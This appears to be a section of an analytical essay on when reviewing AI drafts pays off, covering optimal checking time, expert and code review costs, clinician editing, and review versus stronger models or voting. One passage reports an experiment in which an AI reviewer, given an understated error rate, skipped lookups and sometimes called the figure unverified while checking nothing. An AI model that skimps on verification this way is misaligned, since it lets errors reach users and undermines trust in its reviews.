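
### How long to check

The break-even rule treats a review as all or nothing, but a person can also check a draft quickly or slowly. Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* includes a model of how long to check. A draft contains an error with probability $q$, and the checker decides in advance to spend $V$ minutes on it. If there is an error, finding it takes $\kappa$ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it in time is $1-e^{-V/\kappa}$. Repairing it takes $R$ minutes. If it escapes, it costs $c$ minutes later, often someone else's. (In this model, $c$ is a cost and not the catch rate.)

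The model assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, that there are no false alarms, and that the checker knows the true error rate and wants to minimise the total time lost.

After $V$ minutes, one more minute finds an error with a probability of about $(q/\kappa)e^{-V/\kappa}$, and each error found saves $c-R$ minutes. Even the first minute is a waste of time unless $q$ is above

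$$q^\dagger=\frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

Above that rate, the checker should continue until another minute of checking saves only a minute, which happens after

$$V^*=\kappa\ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}$$

Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to sort out if it reaches users. The threshold is then 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors that escape |
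|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

When the drafting model's error rate falls from 20% to 1%, the checker saves 15 minutes per draft, but users see just as many errors. This is because the checker stops once the chance of a remaining error is too small to justify another minute. That point depends on how long errors take to find and how much harm they do, so with a worse model the checker just takes longer to reach it. Users see fewer errors only when the model is so good that its drafts aren't worth checking at all.

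Making errors easier to find helps both users and the checker. If each figure in a draft linked to its source and the average search fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of errors that escape would fall to 0.42%. At an error rate of 10%, checking time would also fall, from 12.3 minutes to 7.9.

The escape rate is exactly constant only because of the assumptions. Lijo calculates that if the checker stops at the first error found, 0.60% of drafts go out with an error when the model errs 30% of the time and 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time, so slightly more errors get through with a better model. The calculation also assumes that the checker is equally skilled at every error rate, while the experiments on rare targets suggest that people get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer.

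Another doubtful assumption is that the checker cares about all the time lost to an escaped error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which analyses a similar model, shows that using AI can benefit a worker while harming the institution. In the example above, a checker who bears only 60 of the 600 minutes has a threshold of 5/50, or 10%. That checker has no reason to look at drafts from a model that is wrong 8% of the time, although the organisation would want about 11 minutes of checking.

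### Trusting the drafting model too much

A checker who underestimates the error rate will finish sooner and let more errors through. If the checker thinks errors are $m$ times rarer than they are, but still thinks some checking is worthwhile, the expected loss per draft is

$$\kappa(m-1-\ln m)$$

With the same figures as before and $m=10$, the checker seems to save about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes once we count the extra errors. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes, so overestimating it is safer than underestimating it.

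Lijo tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the financial briefs described earlier, which each had nine figures to look up. The prompt set a lookup at 3 minutes and an escaped error at 10 hours. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, so it saves time overall when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer mostly followed this arithmetic. At 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in 54% of them, and at 10% or more it always did. The model of checking predicts that checking increases gradually as the rate rises, but the reviewer checked either nothing or everything in 96% of these reviews. Partial checks were useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors in another part of the experiment.

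When the prompt gave the error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the wrong figures that got through led to an expected loss of 135 minutes per brief. The reviewer still corrected every error its lookups exposed, so the lower stated rate didn't make it more willing to accept wrong figures when it saw the evidence.

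Telling the reviewer in the prompt to treat the claimed record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. A builder would probably do better to set a fixed number of lookups in software. The experiment tested only one model, and its prompt stated the costs, so it provides little evidence of how much people would check.

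### An hour of expert time

Human review can be expensive for substantial work. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own jobs, such as legal documents and engineering designs. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes, worth $361, to complete one of the 220 tasks in the public set. Assessing a model's version took an expert 109 minutes, worth $86. An $86 review with a 10% chance of catching an error pays for itself only if the error would do more than $860 of harm.

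OpenAI's announcement said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, which counts only the time the model takes. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens if an expert reviews the draft and redoes the task whenever the draft isn't good enough. With $M$ for the model's time, $R$ for the review, $H$ for the expert's own work and $w$ for the share of drafts that beat the expert's version, the average time is

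$$M+R+(1-w)H$$

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of comparisons, so the total time with a single try comes to 360 minutes, only 1.12 times faster than the expert alone. If the expert tries the model repeatedly before doing the task unaided, the speedup rises to 1.39 times. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, a single try was slower than working unaided because experts spent so much time reviewing drafts they then discarded.

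The calculation probably makes GPT-5 look too slow, because it assumes that the expert redoes the task from scratch whenever the model's draft loses. Other experts who looked at losing drafts most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and they preferred the model's version in about 23% of ratings. Lijo instead lets the time needed to fix a failed draft range from zero to that of a full redo, which gives a speedup between 1.12 and 3.56. Even a perfect model that answered instantly couldn't exceed a speedup of 3.7 (404/109) unless review became faster.

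GPT-5 is old by now, and a newer model that won 80% of comparisons and took as long as GPT-5 would be about 2.1 times as fast as an expert in this calculation. More than half of the remaining time would be review. These figures exclude errors that the reviewer misses. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic if someone used them, so the harm from missed errors could outweigh the time saved.

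### The price of a code review

Anthropic sells a service called *Code Review*, in which several agents check a software change for different kinds of bug at the same time. A further step checks each suspected bug against the code to remove false alarms. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. The cost multiplies if a team sets the service to run again whenever a programmer updates the change. By default the findings are comments, so programmers can still merge the change.

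At $20 each, reviews pay for themselves if one in 50 prevents a bug that would cost $1,000. Reviewing each change five times costs $100, so the reviews would have to prevent such a bug in one change out of ten.

According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026), the share of the company's own code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Code Review found something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. That low rate is encouraging, but engineers may ignore useless comments without marking them, so the false-alarm rate could be higher. The figures also don't measure how many bugs Code Review missed. To set a budget, a team would need to record which findings led to a fix and estimate what each bug would have cost.

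### When editing takes as long as writing

Hardly anyone proposes sending AI replies to patients without review, so the practical comparison is between reviewing an AI's draft and writing the reply unaided. In July 2026, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reported on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, and said that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves.

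For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues trained models on about 144,000 conversations and tested drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. A judge model compared each draft with a clinician's reply and estimated how much the clinician would have to add and delete, but the study didn't measure anyone's time. On a public set of 100 partly synthetic messages, the best drafts reduced the estimated editing by 25% to 26%. On 300 real messages, where privacy rules kept the researchers from using commercial models, none of the small models they tested reduced it by more than 14% on average.

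These scores may understate the quality of the drafts, because a draft can differ from the clinician's reply and still be good enough to send. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it reduced the estimated editing by only 24%, about as much as the best models' drafts did. The scores also exclude the time spent deciding whether a sentence is right, which may take longer than deleting it.

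Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, told Dartmouth that colleagues say drafts save about 25% of the time spent on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps much only if clinicians need to edit less than 30% of it, and that editing 75% could take longer than starting again. The researchers plan to measure actual editing time next.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes earlier studies that measured time in clinics. In one trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and they sent longer replies. In another study, clinicians used only about a fifth of the drafts, and their reading and writing times didn't change, though they reported less exhaustion. An organisation that counted only the saved typing would miss the time staff spend reading drafts they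 don't use.

### Spending the money on a better draft

A builder could use the resources for a review to produce a better draft instead. Comparing reviewed answers only with the original drafts leaves out this alternative. When the small model Qwen3-8B reviewed maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose by 33.2 percentage points. But when Qwen answered the questions by itself, it was 6.4 points more accurate than the reviewed answers and needed only one call.

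*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) tested 48 pairs of open models on maths, general knowledge, code and reasoning. Each model in a pair reviewed the other's answers and could rewrite them. The result was significantly better than the stronger model alone in only 9 of the 96 combinations, though review cost 2.6 to 2.8 times as much on average.

The reviewers tended to follow the draft. When the draft was wrong but the reviewer would have been right alone, the final answer was right only 40% of the time with the stronger model as reviewer and 17% with the weaker one. It was better to use the two calls to have both models answer separately, then let a small classifier choose between the answers. This was 4.2 points more accurate than review by the stronger model and 2.7 points more accurate than review by the weaker one, and it cost less in every pair, though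 the classifier needed labelled questions for training.

The models were small, and most ran without extended reasoning. But *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang and Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern with stronger models on 116 programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's reviews raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that passed from 71.6% to 89.7%, but 91.4% of the programs Claude wrote itself passed without review. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, that share fell to 82.8%. The reviewers couldn't run tests, and doing so might have prevented some of the damage.

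A stronger model costs more per call, but the extra cost is often small compared with the harm of an error. Zellinger and Thomson found that, on hard maths questions, reasoning models were more economical once a mistake cost more than one cent, assuming waiting cost nothing. When waiting cost $10 per minute, the threshold rose to $10. In Lijo's comparison, having Claude Haiku 5.5 draft 20 briefs and Sonnet review them cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write them. Neither arrangement let any errors through.

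Instead of checking its answer, a model can reason for longer in its first attempt. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) gave a small model up to 4,096 tokens to solve a maths problem and up to 4,096 more to check its answer. Checking only the answers that seemed likely to benefit gave an accuracy of 76.3%. Allowing the model up to 8,192 tokens for the first attempt gave 76.0% and used 28% fewer tokens in total. Many of the answers that the check repaired had been cut off by the shorter limit, so a longer attempt may have less of an advantage when the first limit is adequate. On common-sense questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%.

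Debate between models also compares badly with voting. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate generated about as many tokens as a vote among nine answers but was no more accurate, and often less. Debate used 2.3 to 4.1 times as many tokens in total because the models kept rereading one another's messages. *PACE* (2026) lists several other comparisons with matched budgets in which a single model or a simple vote did at least as well as debate.

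Extra checking can still be worth the money when each check has a specific job. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) built practice websites for AI agents and measured how many of the tasks on them were feasible. The share was 70.4% when one model checked everything and 87.4% when a system sent each kind of defect to a targeted check, with nearly the same number of tokens. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) calculated that voting among answers from a cheap model would cost less than using an expensive reasoning model on a puzzle with over a million tiny steps. Few products have steps that small and easy to compare.

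The table shows which of these comparisons held the budget equal.

| Comparison | Was the budget equal? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review or the stronger model alone (Zhang and Shrestha) | No, review cost 2.6–2.8 times as much | Review better in 9 of 96 combinations |
| Review or a choice between two separate answers (Zhang and Shrestha) | Two main calls each, but review cost more | Choosing better by 2.7–4.2 points |
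| Claude reviewing GPT or Claude alone (Xiang and Zhang) | No, two model runs against one | 89.7% with review, 91.4% alone |
| Checking or a longer first attempt (Dip and colleagues) | Same maximum, but checking used more | About equal on maths |
| Debate or voting (*Beyond Symmetric Agents*) | Equal for generated tokens only | Debate equal or worse |
| One general check or several targeted ones (*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*) | Nearly | Targeted checks better by 17 points |

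None of these studies compared spending on review with spending the same amount on better sources. The closest evidence is Kumar and colleagues' finding that showing a cheap judge the source helped more than paying for an expensive judge. Better sources would presumably help the drafting model as well.

Most of these tests also let the reviewer change the answer and then measured average accuracy. A reviewer that only flags errors for a person can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, so it may do better than the reviewers in these tests. A builder can test this by first giving the drafting model the best sources and a reasonable reasoning budget, then measuring how many errors remain. The break-even rule should use that error rate as $b$, rather than the rate from the cheaper draft.
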